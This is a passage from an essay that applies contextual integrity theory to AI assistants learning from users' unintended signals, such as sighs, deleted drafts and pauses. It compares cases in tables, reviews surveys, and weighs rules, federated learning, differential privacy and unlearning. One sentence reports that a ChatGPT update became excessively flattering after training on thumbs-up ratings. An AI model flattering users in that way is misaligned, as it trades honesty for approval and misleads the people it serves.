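The evaluations don't justify it. Ruth may get shorter introductions one day, but most of the benefit goes to the company and the call centres. Her daughter may be in the recording, and callers may suffer if the company has misread the sigh. As for wider values, people are less free at home if they have to watch their breathing. A better call-centre model doesn't serve the purposes of a kitchen, such as making dinner and being with one's family, and a family that found out might well unplug the speaker.

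The theory is useful in practice because it shows how changing one element can change the verdict. If the speaker skips the introduction and keeps nothing, it does much the same as a considerate person in the room would. If the company asks for recordings and pays for them, the transmission principle changes and Ruth may have good reason to agree, but her agreement would not cover her guests.

The sale of the model doesn't fit the five elements well. If nobody can recover Ruth's sigh from the model, the call centres receive no information about her, so there may be no second flow to evaluate. She would object to how her sigh was used. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a sixth element, and that she was increasingly persuaded because one company can get another's data by buying the company. Training is at least as good a reason to add it. Without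 a sixth element, or a transmission principle that names the purpose, keeping a sigh to fix a faulty microphone would look the same as keeping it to train a model.

### A sender who sends nothing

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider define the sender as the "contextual actor transmitting the information". Ruth only breathed out, and calling her the sender suggests that she gave the company something, which is the point in dispute. Calling the speaker the sender is more accurate, but then the company is in effect sending information to itself.

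Nissenbaum chose the word "flow" because "share" and "collect" carry assumptions about who did what, so she clearly didn't want to limit the theory to deliberate messages. An analyst can keep her five elements by naming the device as the sender and using the transmission principle to record whether Ruth told the company on purpose, the company overheard her, or it captured something she didn't notice. Nissenbaum allows an endless variety of transmission principles, so this needs no change to the theory. But the distinction between intended and unintended signals then depends on a single element, which an analyst could easily fill in carelessly.

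The type of information can be uncertain too. Nissenbaum uses the term *data primitives* for recordings that mean nothing until someone interprets them, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click. She compares them to a mark in wet sand, which one person sees as a footprint and a tracker may see as a sign that an escaped prisoner came this way. People have norms about prisoners and illnesses but none about pulses, so a primitive can fall outside the norms altogether. A maker of smart lighting once insisted to privacy researchers that he couldn't design privacy into motion sensors, because their readings had nothing to do with privacy.

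A sigh isn't quite a primitive, since everyone in the kitchen has some idea what it means. The pointer positions in Chang and colleagues' experiment and the gaps between Ruth's keystrokes are much closer to primitives.

Nissenbaum rejects an assumption that companies tend to make, that they may draw any conclusion from raw data they hold properly. This assumption is close to Mainz's principle about inferences. By analogy, farmers need ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, but the fact that it is legal does not justify making a bomb from it. Concern about a product can also lead to restrictions on its ingredients, as when the American government proposed in 2011 to register people who buy large amounts of the fertiliser. In the same way, strict norms about pregnancy might limit what a shop does with its records of who buys vitamins. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it treated a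 partner's name as data about sexual orientation.

The bomb example shows that harmless ingredients can make a harmful product, but one still needs the three evaluations to tell which inferences are harmful in this way. Nissenbaum also points out that machine learning can single people out for different treatment without using any named category. A model trained on sighs might do this, and then nobody could say what type of information it had learned.

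### The cases side by side

The first table describes the main cases by the five elements, with the invented kitchen case at the end.

| Case | Sender | Subject | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's count of drafts | Code in the browser | User | Facebook | Whether and where someone withheld a post | Automatic, without the text |
| Web forms | Trackers' code on the page | Visitor | Tracking companies | Email address | Before the visitor submits it |
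| Mouse and gaze experiment | Researchers' website | Paid worker | Researchers | Pointer and gaze positions, ratings | Agreement beforehand, for pay |
| Emotiv headset | Headset | Wearer | Emotiv | Brain activity | Acceptance of the product's terms |
| Cursor | Code editor | Programmer | Cursor | Edits kept, complaints | Choice at sign-up |
| GitHub Copilot | Coding assistant | Individual user | GitHub, Microsoft | Code, suggestions accepted or changed | Unless the user opts out |
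| Alexa's corrections | Person speaking to the device | Household | Amazon | Repeated and abandoned requests | Part of using the service |
| Meta's recordings | Software on the laptop | Employee, correspondents | Meta | Keystrokes, clicks, screen images | Employer's order |
| Sigh in the kitchen | Smart speaker | Ruth, anyone with her | Speaker's maker | Sigh, read as dissatisfaction | Captured without her noticing |

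The second table shows what each case was like for the people concerned.

| Case | Did they know? | Could they refuse? | Did they gain anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's count of drafts | Probably not | Not in any obvious way | Perhaps better tools for choosing an audience |
| Web forms | Hardly ever | Refusing made almost no difference | Sometimes a discount offer |
| Mouse and gaze experiment | Yes | Yes | Pay |
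| Emotiv headset | What the terms told them | They could withdraw, according to Emotiv | Use of the headset |
| Cursor | In general terms | Yes | A newer model within hours |
| GitHub Copilot | If they saw the notice | Yes, and keep every feature | Better suggestions, according to GitHub |
| Alexa's corrections | That Amazon heard their requests | Perhaps only by not using Alexa | Fewer failed requests |
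| Meta's recordings | Employees did, correspondents probably not | No, apart from later pauses and a few exemptions | Nothing beyond their salary |
| Sigh in the kitchen | No | Only by muting the speaker | Very little |

In almost every case, the sender is software or equipment that the recipient built, so it is misleading to say that users "share" this information. The company decides what its program sends, and the user usually can't see it happen. Alexa is the main exception, because people addressed their requests to the device.

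The cases differ most in whether people knew about the data collection and whether they could refuse it. Meta's employees knew a good deal about the recording but could do almost nothing about it. Copilot users can refuse in a minute, but only if they know there is something to refuse. Visitors to the leaky websites didn't know about the collection and couldn't refuse it, even when they clicked a button to reject tracking. Only the paid workers clearly had knowledge, a choice and a reward.

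The five elements don't capture what people gain from the use of their signals. Cursor's programmers and Alexa's customers got a better version of the tool they were using, while Meta's employees were helping to build agents that might replace them. This difference belongs in the evaluation of interests, and it separates Cursor from Meta about as sharply as consent does.

Third parties do badly in every case. The colleague in Dublin whose messages appeared on an American screen, the client whose code passes through someone's personal Copilot account, and a guest in Ruth's kitchen mostly didn't know, couldn't refuse and gained nothing. An entry such as "yes" for the main user can hide how all of these people were treated.

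"Yes" can also be too generous for the main user. GitHub and Cursor offer clearer opt-outs than some chatbots have. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of AI developers' privacy policies, found that Google and Meta gave no clear way to opt out of training on chats. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, Anthropic treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use data even from people who had opted out.

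Explicit feedback can also carry unintended signals. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that most of the products it examined didn't tell users what would happen to their feedback or what other data would be sent with it. Only two participants mentioned that the company might receive data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history.

### Habit, novelty and overlapping settings

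Contextual integrity presumes against practices that depart from existing norms, but a new practice may replace an old one if it is morally better. Nissenbaum makes this allowance in passages from her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, collected by Internet2, a consortium of American universities. On a lecture slide, Nissenbaum (2013) wrote, "This is a terribly conservative theory!", and a theory that counts any departure from existing norms against a practice does seem to oppose almost everything new.

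Nissenbaum starts by favouring existing norms because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. Critics may reply that they reflect whatever suited the powerful, and she concedes that this may be so. In workplaces, for example, a presumption in favour of employers' habit of inspecting company laptops would seem to help Meta. But under her theory, Meta must still explain why that habit should extend to training a replacement.

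In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warns of the opposite danger. Companies can change norms in small steps. Once people are used to a practice, it no longer departs from any norm, and the theory supports it as it did the practice it replaced. GitHub's remark that other companies also train on users' data is an early appeal to a new norm of this kind.

Nissenbaum's 2019 definition requires flows to conform to *legitimate* norms, so she can answer that an established norm may still fail on moral grounds. But in her and Shvartzshnaider's procedure, the analysis stops as soon as a flow conforms. Someone has to challenge the norm itself, and few people will if it changed gradually enough. This seems a more serious problem than conservatism for AI assistants, because habits around their use are forming now.

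There may also be no settled norms for new assistants to break, such as norms about what a text box may do with an eleven-second pause. In 2019 Nissenbaum accepted that many practices have no useful precedent, and said that one can then describe the flow and go straight to the three evaluations. That makes the theory usable, but it gives less guidance. Diamantis objects that the theory leaves a judge to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and many other values without ranking them, which favours whoever has the better lawyers. A rule based on consent is cruder, but it identifies some clear violations, such as a company's failure to tell anyone what it was doing. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would work better overall.

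Settings overlap as well. Defenders of the theory have compared a search engine to a public library, where what people read is confidential. Diamantis replies that the company could call its users customers instead, and that the library comparison can backfire, because a library may ask for identification before it lends a book. An assistant is even harder to assign to one setting. When Ruth is in her kitchen dictating a letter to her flour supplier, she is at home, at work and using a commercial service all at once.

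In Nissenbaum's procedure, the analyst identifies the main setting and any others nested within it. It may be more useful to try each plausible setting and see whether the answers agree. Using the sigh breaks the norms of all of them. A shopkeeper, for example, may notice a customer's sigh and rearrange the shelves, but doesn't record it and sell the recording. The Copilot case is less clear. Programmers who contribute to open-source projects are used to others learning from their code, while a programmer working for a client owes the client confidentiality, so the theory can't settle the case until someone decides which programmer the default is for.

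### What people say they accept

If privacy depends on people's expectations, surveys should help to identify those expectations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) used contextual integrity to design a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. They gave each user 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received the user's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in the recipient, the location, the topic of the conversations and the purpose. They also varied in whether the user had been asked or told, and whether anyone had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details.

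On average, participants rated these uses 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference. Ratings were about four points lower when users were not told than when they were asked first, two points lower when identifying details remained, and one point lower without anonymisation. Ratings were about the same when users were told but not asked as when they were asked. But even with every safeguard, the estimated rating for a typical scenario was only about 41, so the safeguards did not make the uses acceptable to most people.

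It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was training AI models, advertising or fighting terrorism. This seems to count against contextual integrity, which says that recipients and types of information matter, but in every scenario the conversations went to an outside organisation, and participants may have objected to that before considering anything else.

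Other answers in the same survey fit the theory better. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (62.9 out of 100). They were much less willing to let it use their search history (34.9) or email (16.6), or to let their chat history help moderate their social media feeds (32.6). They seem to accept that a chatbot learns from chats, but object when information moves between settings.

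*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying unintended signals. It surveyed 530 people in 52 countries about six ways of personalising an AI model. Participants rated the acceptability of active methods, which rely on what people deliberately tell the system, at 74.2 out of 100, and that of passive methods, which infer preferences from other information, at 52.5. They liked the use of ratings and stated preferences most, and physiological responses and psychological characteristics least. They found chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

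In the same study, behaviour was a poor guide to what people preferred. Participants talked to four models at once. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A developer who relied on such behaviour would use a method people like less and learn less about what they want.

These are opinions about personalisation, which benefits the person whose data it uses. People might be less willing to let their data train a model for strangers. The participants had also volunteered for a second study after giving their preferences in an earlier one, so they may be more relaxed about their data than most people. Neither survey included a question about whether a company may use a person's sighs or deleted sentences to train a product for others.

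Complaints suggest how some people react when they later learn how their data was used. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI, quotes someone who was "completely horrified" to learn that a platform's partnership with an AI company had put two years of their posts into training. They had published those posts on purpose. Such complaints can't show how common this reaction is, because people who don't mind rarely post about it. But Nissenbaum treats surprise and anger as signs that a practice may have broken a norm.

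## Rules for deployed assistants

People often learn how a company used their data only after it has trained a model on it. Objecting is hard by then, so rules for AI assistants have to apply earlier, when an engineer decides what to log. The cases so far suggest eight rules, four that would prohibit certain signals or conclusions and four that would change who has to agree and how.

### What companies and regulators say now

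Policies on voice come closest to covering involuntary signals, since people who share a recording share their sighs and pauses along with their words. OpenAI asks consumers before training on their audio, while the French developer Mistral AI may train on voice messages from its consumer plans unless the user opts out.

Regulators have said more about AI training in general than about learning from people's behaviour. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), considers it relevant whether a person's data change the service only for that person or for all customers. Cornelißen explains that the Council's position on AI training does not require consent. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* found no official standards for privacy or transparency in feedback tools.

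### Putting some signals off limits

The strictest rule would prohibit training on involuntary signals, even with permission. The developer of a text assistant would comply by not logging pauses or sensor readings. Compliance is harder for a model that processes sound directly, because a sigh is in the same recording as the words. The developer would have to train it on transcripts, or on the same words read by a synthetic voice.

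The argument for this rule is that people can't hold these signals back, so their permission gives them little control over what they reveal. Developers may also lose less useful feedback under the rule than they fear. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of users' experience with AI assistants, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions and found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and only 65 explicit dislikes. Repeated and rephrased requests are ambiguous, but they are messages, so a developer could still learn from them. Explicit ratings have problems too. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, partly because of a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

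A rule against learning from unintended signals mainly burdens people who would gladly contribute theirs. The rule must also be defined by what the person meant to do, not by which sensor recorded the signal. Someone who can't speak or type may control a computer with her eyes, which makes her gaze a deliberate message, and a ban on eye trackers would exclude her.

A milder rule would let the assistant react to a sigh but not keep it. OpenAI's temporary chats apply a similar rule to whole conversations. They stay out of the user's history and create no memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on them while they remain temporary. To follow this rule for a sigh, the developer would hold the signal in working memory, keep it out of logs and crash reports, and erase it when the session ends.

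Training on transcripts can undermine this rule. Suppose Ruth sighs and the assistant offers a shorter draft. If she lets the developer train on her transcripts, the next model may learn from that offer, even though nobody kept the audio. To prevent this, the developer would have to mark replies triggered by involuntary signals and leave them out of the training data.

Using these signals within a session is easier to defend than training on them, but engineers can't investigate a fault without some record of it. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, which include many that recognise emotions, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. For many faults, it might be enough to keep counts, such as how often users turned down a shorter draft.

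The easiest rule to follow is that the app discards abandoned text on the device. It sends nothing until the user presses send. If she wants her drafts on several devices, the app encrypts them with a key that the company doesn't have. It also discards the timing of her keystrokes, which could reveal that she was angry even if she deleted the angry words. The developer doesn't need to ask anyone for permission, and mainly loses the chance to learn why people abandon what they were writing. Search suggestions would need an exception, because they require sending text while the user is still typing.

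The last of these rules would forbid inferences about mood and health. The developer would not build classifiers or labels for either, and would test whether the finished model treats slow typists differently, for example. Unlike consent, this rule also protects people who never contributed data but whom a model could still assess.

A strict ban on inferring users' moods would prohibit too much. Few people would want an assistant to ignore a user who writes that she plans to hurt herself. The ban might also exclude the label "dissatisfied", on which most learning from reactions depends. A more workable rule would allow judgements about the draft, such as "too long", and prohibit judgements about the user, such as "irritable".

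*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from their behaviour, favours explicit consent over a ban. It warns that users may feel uncomfortable with how much such a system can infer, especially when its conclusions are critical. Users who have never seen such a conclusion may not know what they are agreeing to.

### Changing who agrees

Asking first, separately for each class of signal, lets someone share her edits but not her voice. The developer would store each event with its class and the permission in force at the time, and the training program would reject any event without a matching permission. But five classes and four uses make 20 questions, which hardly anyone would answer carefully. Bans can help by removing most of the questions.

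Users who know what the developer records may also fake their reactions. Cui and colleagues warn that this could cause harm if the system is a robot that moves around a hospital.

The assistant could ask for permission after a particular reaction instead of in advance: "You stopped reading halfway. May we learn from that?" The app would keep its record of the reaction on the device and delete it if the user said no or ignored the question. This is the only rule that could also correct the label on the reaction, because the user can say why she stopped.

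Asking users about these signals interrupts them. *UXBench* recorded 756 cases of skimming in 40,000 sessions, so asking about each one would interrupt at most 2% of sessions. Asking about every repeated or rephrased request could interrupt up to 38%, but a developer could ask about only a small sample of these. Asking works badly for deleted text, because the question would reveal to Ruth that the app had kept the insult she deleted.

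Paying users would give them a reason to let an assistant learn from their unintended signals, and would make the developer consider whether a signal is worth buying. Google PAIR notes that cash is highly motivating but is expensive over time, attracts a particular subset of users and may reduce the quality of feedback. Paying per signal would be a mistake because users would soon learn to produce signals, such as sighs, on purpose. A flat fee or a discount avoids this, but the developer still has to know whom to pay, which makes the data harder to separate from people's accounts.

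Finally, representatives of users could decide which signals a developer may use and how each one is interpreted. The developer would give them the full list of logged events, the labels and the results for different groups of users. Representatives could consider a model's effects on everyone, which no individual can control by refusing consent. But as with collective bargaining, a majority may give away something that a minority wants to keep. The developer may also choose representatives who rarely object.

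### Who says yes

If a developer asks for consent first, the users who agree may differ from those who refuse. In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 500 experienced users and 500 beginners. Short drafts are preferred by 70% of the experienced users but only 20% of the beginners, or 45% of all users.

Suppose 30% of the experienced users and 10% of the beginners opt in.

| | All users | Opted in | Opted in and prefer short drafts | Weight |
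|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 500 | 150 | 105 | 3.33 |
| Beginners | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 115 | |

Of the 200 users who opted in, 115 (57.5%) prefer short drafts. Training on their reactions would teach the assistant to write short drafts, which most users overall don't want.

Weighting can correct this. Each experienced volunteer stands for 3.33 users and each beginner for 10, so the estimate becomes $105 \times 3.33 + 10 \times 10 \approx 450$, which is the right answer. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few beginners count for so much. The 200 volunteers provide only about as much information as 150 people chosen at random.

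Weighting works here because the beginners who opted in have the same preferences as those who didn't. Suppose instead that the more confident beginners volunteer, and 25 of the 50 prefer short drafts. The weighted estimate is then 60%, even further from the truth than the unweighted figure in the first version, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the data. The developer could check by inviting a random sample of users to take part for pay, though some of them would refuse too. The developer also needs to know how many of all users, including those who refused, are beginners. Asking one question at sign-up would be less intrusive than analysing how people type.

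### Keeping data on the device

A developer can collect less data through on-device processing, which runs the model on the user's own phone or computer. For example, a phone can interpret a sigh and shorten a draft in response without the recording leaving the device. This works well for in-session use, but the model must be small enough to run on the device, and the developer learns nothing from the recording.

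*Federated learning* lets developers train a shared model. In its original form, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone works out how the model should change to fit its own data and returns only that change. The server combines the changes and sends out a new version. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers often combine them in a way that hides each phone's contribution.

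*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Even without an opt-in, the older system learned from an unrepresentative group of people. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. Devices that were available more often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part.

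In Google's new federated learning system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of changes to the model. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, inside protected hardware on Google's servers, and the keys expire. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Outsiders can inspect the programs, and device owners can opt out. But the data no longer stay on the phone, as they did in earlier federated learning, so users have to trust the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of it have known weaknesses.

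The system has also only trained models with up to 10 million weights. Qwen3-8B, a small chatbot by current standards, is about 800 times that size. But a reward model that predicts from pauses and scrolling whether someone liked a draft could be much smaller than a chatbot, so federated learning may be practical for the reward model sooner than for the assistant itself.

The public log could also give users' representatives some power over how data is used. Phones could be set to upload data only if the representatives had approved the program that would process it.

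### What differential privacy guarantees

Keeping data on the device doesn't stop the finished model from revealing them. *Differential privacy* limits this risk. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Whatever someone looks for in the finished model, they are almost equally likely to find it whether or not Ruth's data were included. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

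A simple version could help the shop estimate how many customers abandon its form at the phone number. Each browser has a 75% chance of sending the true answer and otherwise sends the opposite. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who gave up as from someone who didn't, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, and nobody can be sure about any one customer. If 300 of 1,000 customers gave up, the shop expects $0.75 \times 300 + 0.25 \times 700 = 400$ reports of "yes". Because it knows the chance of a false report, it can work back from 400 to 300.

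To train a model with differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one contribution can change it and adds random noise. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes guarantees for each example from guarantees for each user. If the guarantee covers each pause separately, even at a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, Ruth's combined protection can weaken to an $\varepsilon$ of 10 when she contributes 100 pauses. Somebody might then learn that she habitually hesitates, even if they can't tell whether she hesitated on a particular occasion.

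Gboard's new system cut the privacy budget, a measure of how much a model may reveal, to a third of what an earlier English model had used, with no noticeable effect on typing speed. Under a standard conversion to $\varepsilon$, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion, this was a drop from about 8.3 to 4.7. In the worst case, even the lower figure would allow one person's data to make some results about 100 times as likely. Real attackers usually learn much less, but users learn little from the label "differentially private" unless the developer also publishes $\varepsilon$ and says what the guarantee protects.

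Differential privacy also conflicts with weighting, the remedy for skewed data. Differential privacy limits each person's influence, while weighting increases the influence of the few beginners who opted in. The developer then has to add more noise or accept a less accurate correction. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups with little data, so the assistant could serve beginners worse both because few opted in and because of the privacy protection.

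### Prediction about anyone

A more basic objection is that these techniques protect the people in the training data but not the people a model assesses. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff points out that a company can use a differentially private model to predict sensitive facts about anyone. He adds that promises of anonymity encourage people to supply the data for such models, and he calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists".

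He is right about the mathematics. Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what Ruth's own data add, and the method exists to let developers safely learn general patterns from everyone else's data. Federated learning also works well for a small model that judges people from their pauses.

Mühlhoff goes further and suggests that companies promote differential privacy to keep discriminatory businesses viable. That is harder to show, and a keyboard that predicts the next word hardly discriminates. His objection best supports combining these techniques with limits on what a model may predict. Google's public log would not enforce such limits by itself. Daly and colleagues' system lets a developer keep secret how a program processes each user's data, as long as the privacy guarantee holds. Outsiders could therefore confirm the guarantee without learning, for example, that the program labels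 slow typists as depressed.

### Changing one's mind after training

Suppose Ruth gives permission and withdraws it a year later. The developer can easily stop collecting her reactions and delete the log. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation for future training. OpenAI deletes the audio of a deleted chat within 30 days, unless the user had shared it for training and OpenAI has already separated it from her account. Separating recordings from accounts protects users from anyone who reads the data, but the company may then be unable to find a recording that a user wants deleted.

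Removing her influence from the model is much harder. Attempts to do this without retraining the whole model are called *machine unlearning*. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Yoon, Jun and No, argues that the term should apply only if the result is close to what retraining without her data would have produced. One common definition of "close" applies the inequality from differential privacy in both directions between the unlearned and retrained models. Exact unlearning is rarely achievable for large models.

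Researchers therefore often aim for less than a match with a retrained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a retrained model can't serve as a direct reference for models of this size, and defines the goal as no longer memorising the deleted content while keeping everything else. This goal is reasonable for a leaked address, but it doesn't help with Ruth's pauses, because the model never memorised them. Her eleven-second pause became a zero, and training on that zero made the model slightly less likely to write long drafts.

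Yoon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning data without permission and then stops it from answering the same problems. If the data made the model better at mathematics generally, the model keeps that improvement. Many tests of unlearning would not detect this because they check only whether the model repeats particular answers.

The EDPB suggests a waiting period before training. This would give Ruth time to object, but it is incompatible with a system like Cursor's, which trains within hours. A developer could instead keep what the assistant learns from behaviour in a small add-on to the main model, and rebuild the add-on every month from the data of people who still agree. Withdrawal would then take effect at the next rebuild. Strong per-user differential privacy would also help, since it limits each person's influence on the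 model from the start, though the guarantee weakens if thousands of people withdraw together.

A developer who does none of this should say, when asking for permission, that training can't be undone, because the promise "you can change your mind at any time" would apply only to future data.

### Permissions for each signal and use

All eight rules allow an assistant to act on a complaint the user has typed, and none allows a developer to train on sighs by default. They differ mainly on whether a user's permission is enough. It is enough under the rules based on asking first, asking back or paying her. The bans would apply even if she agreed, because she may not understand what she reveals or because the resulting model affects other people. Representatives could also refuse something she would have accepted.

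The grid combines the rules for consumer assistants. Where they conflict, the grid generally applies the bans to everyday use but allows volunteers to contribute sensitive signals to separate studies if they give the kind of consent that research requires. Cells are marked "Disputed" where a ban would apply even if the user were willing.

| Class of signal | Record | Draw inferences about the person | Use in the session | Train |
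|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages meant for the assistant | Yes, while the service needs them | Disputed: only what the task requires | Yes | Ask first |
| Acts done for another purpose | Briefly, after a clear notice | Disputed: nothing about mood or health | Yes | Ask first |
| Abandoned text | Disputed: only on the device, apart from anonymous totals | Disputed: no | Only for visible features, such as search suggestions | Disputed: no |
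| Involuntary expression | Disputed: no | Disputed: no | Yes, if the user can see the effect and switch it off | Disputed: only in a separate study |
| Bodily and brain signals | Disputed: only for a feature the user has turned on | Disputed: only what that feature is for | Only for a feature the user has turned on | Disputed: only in a separate study |
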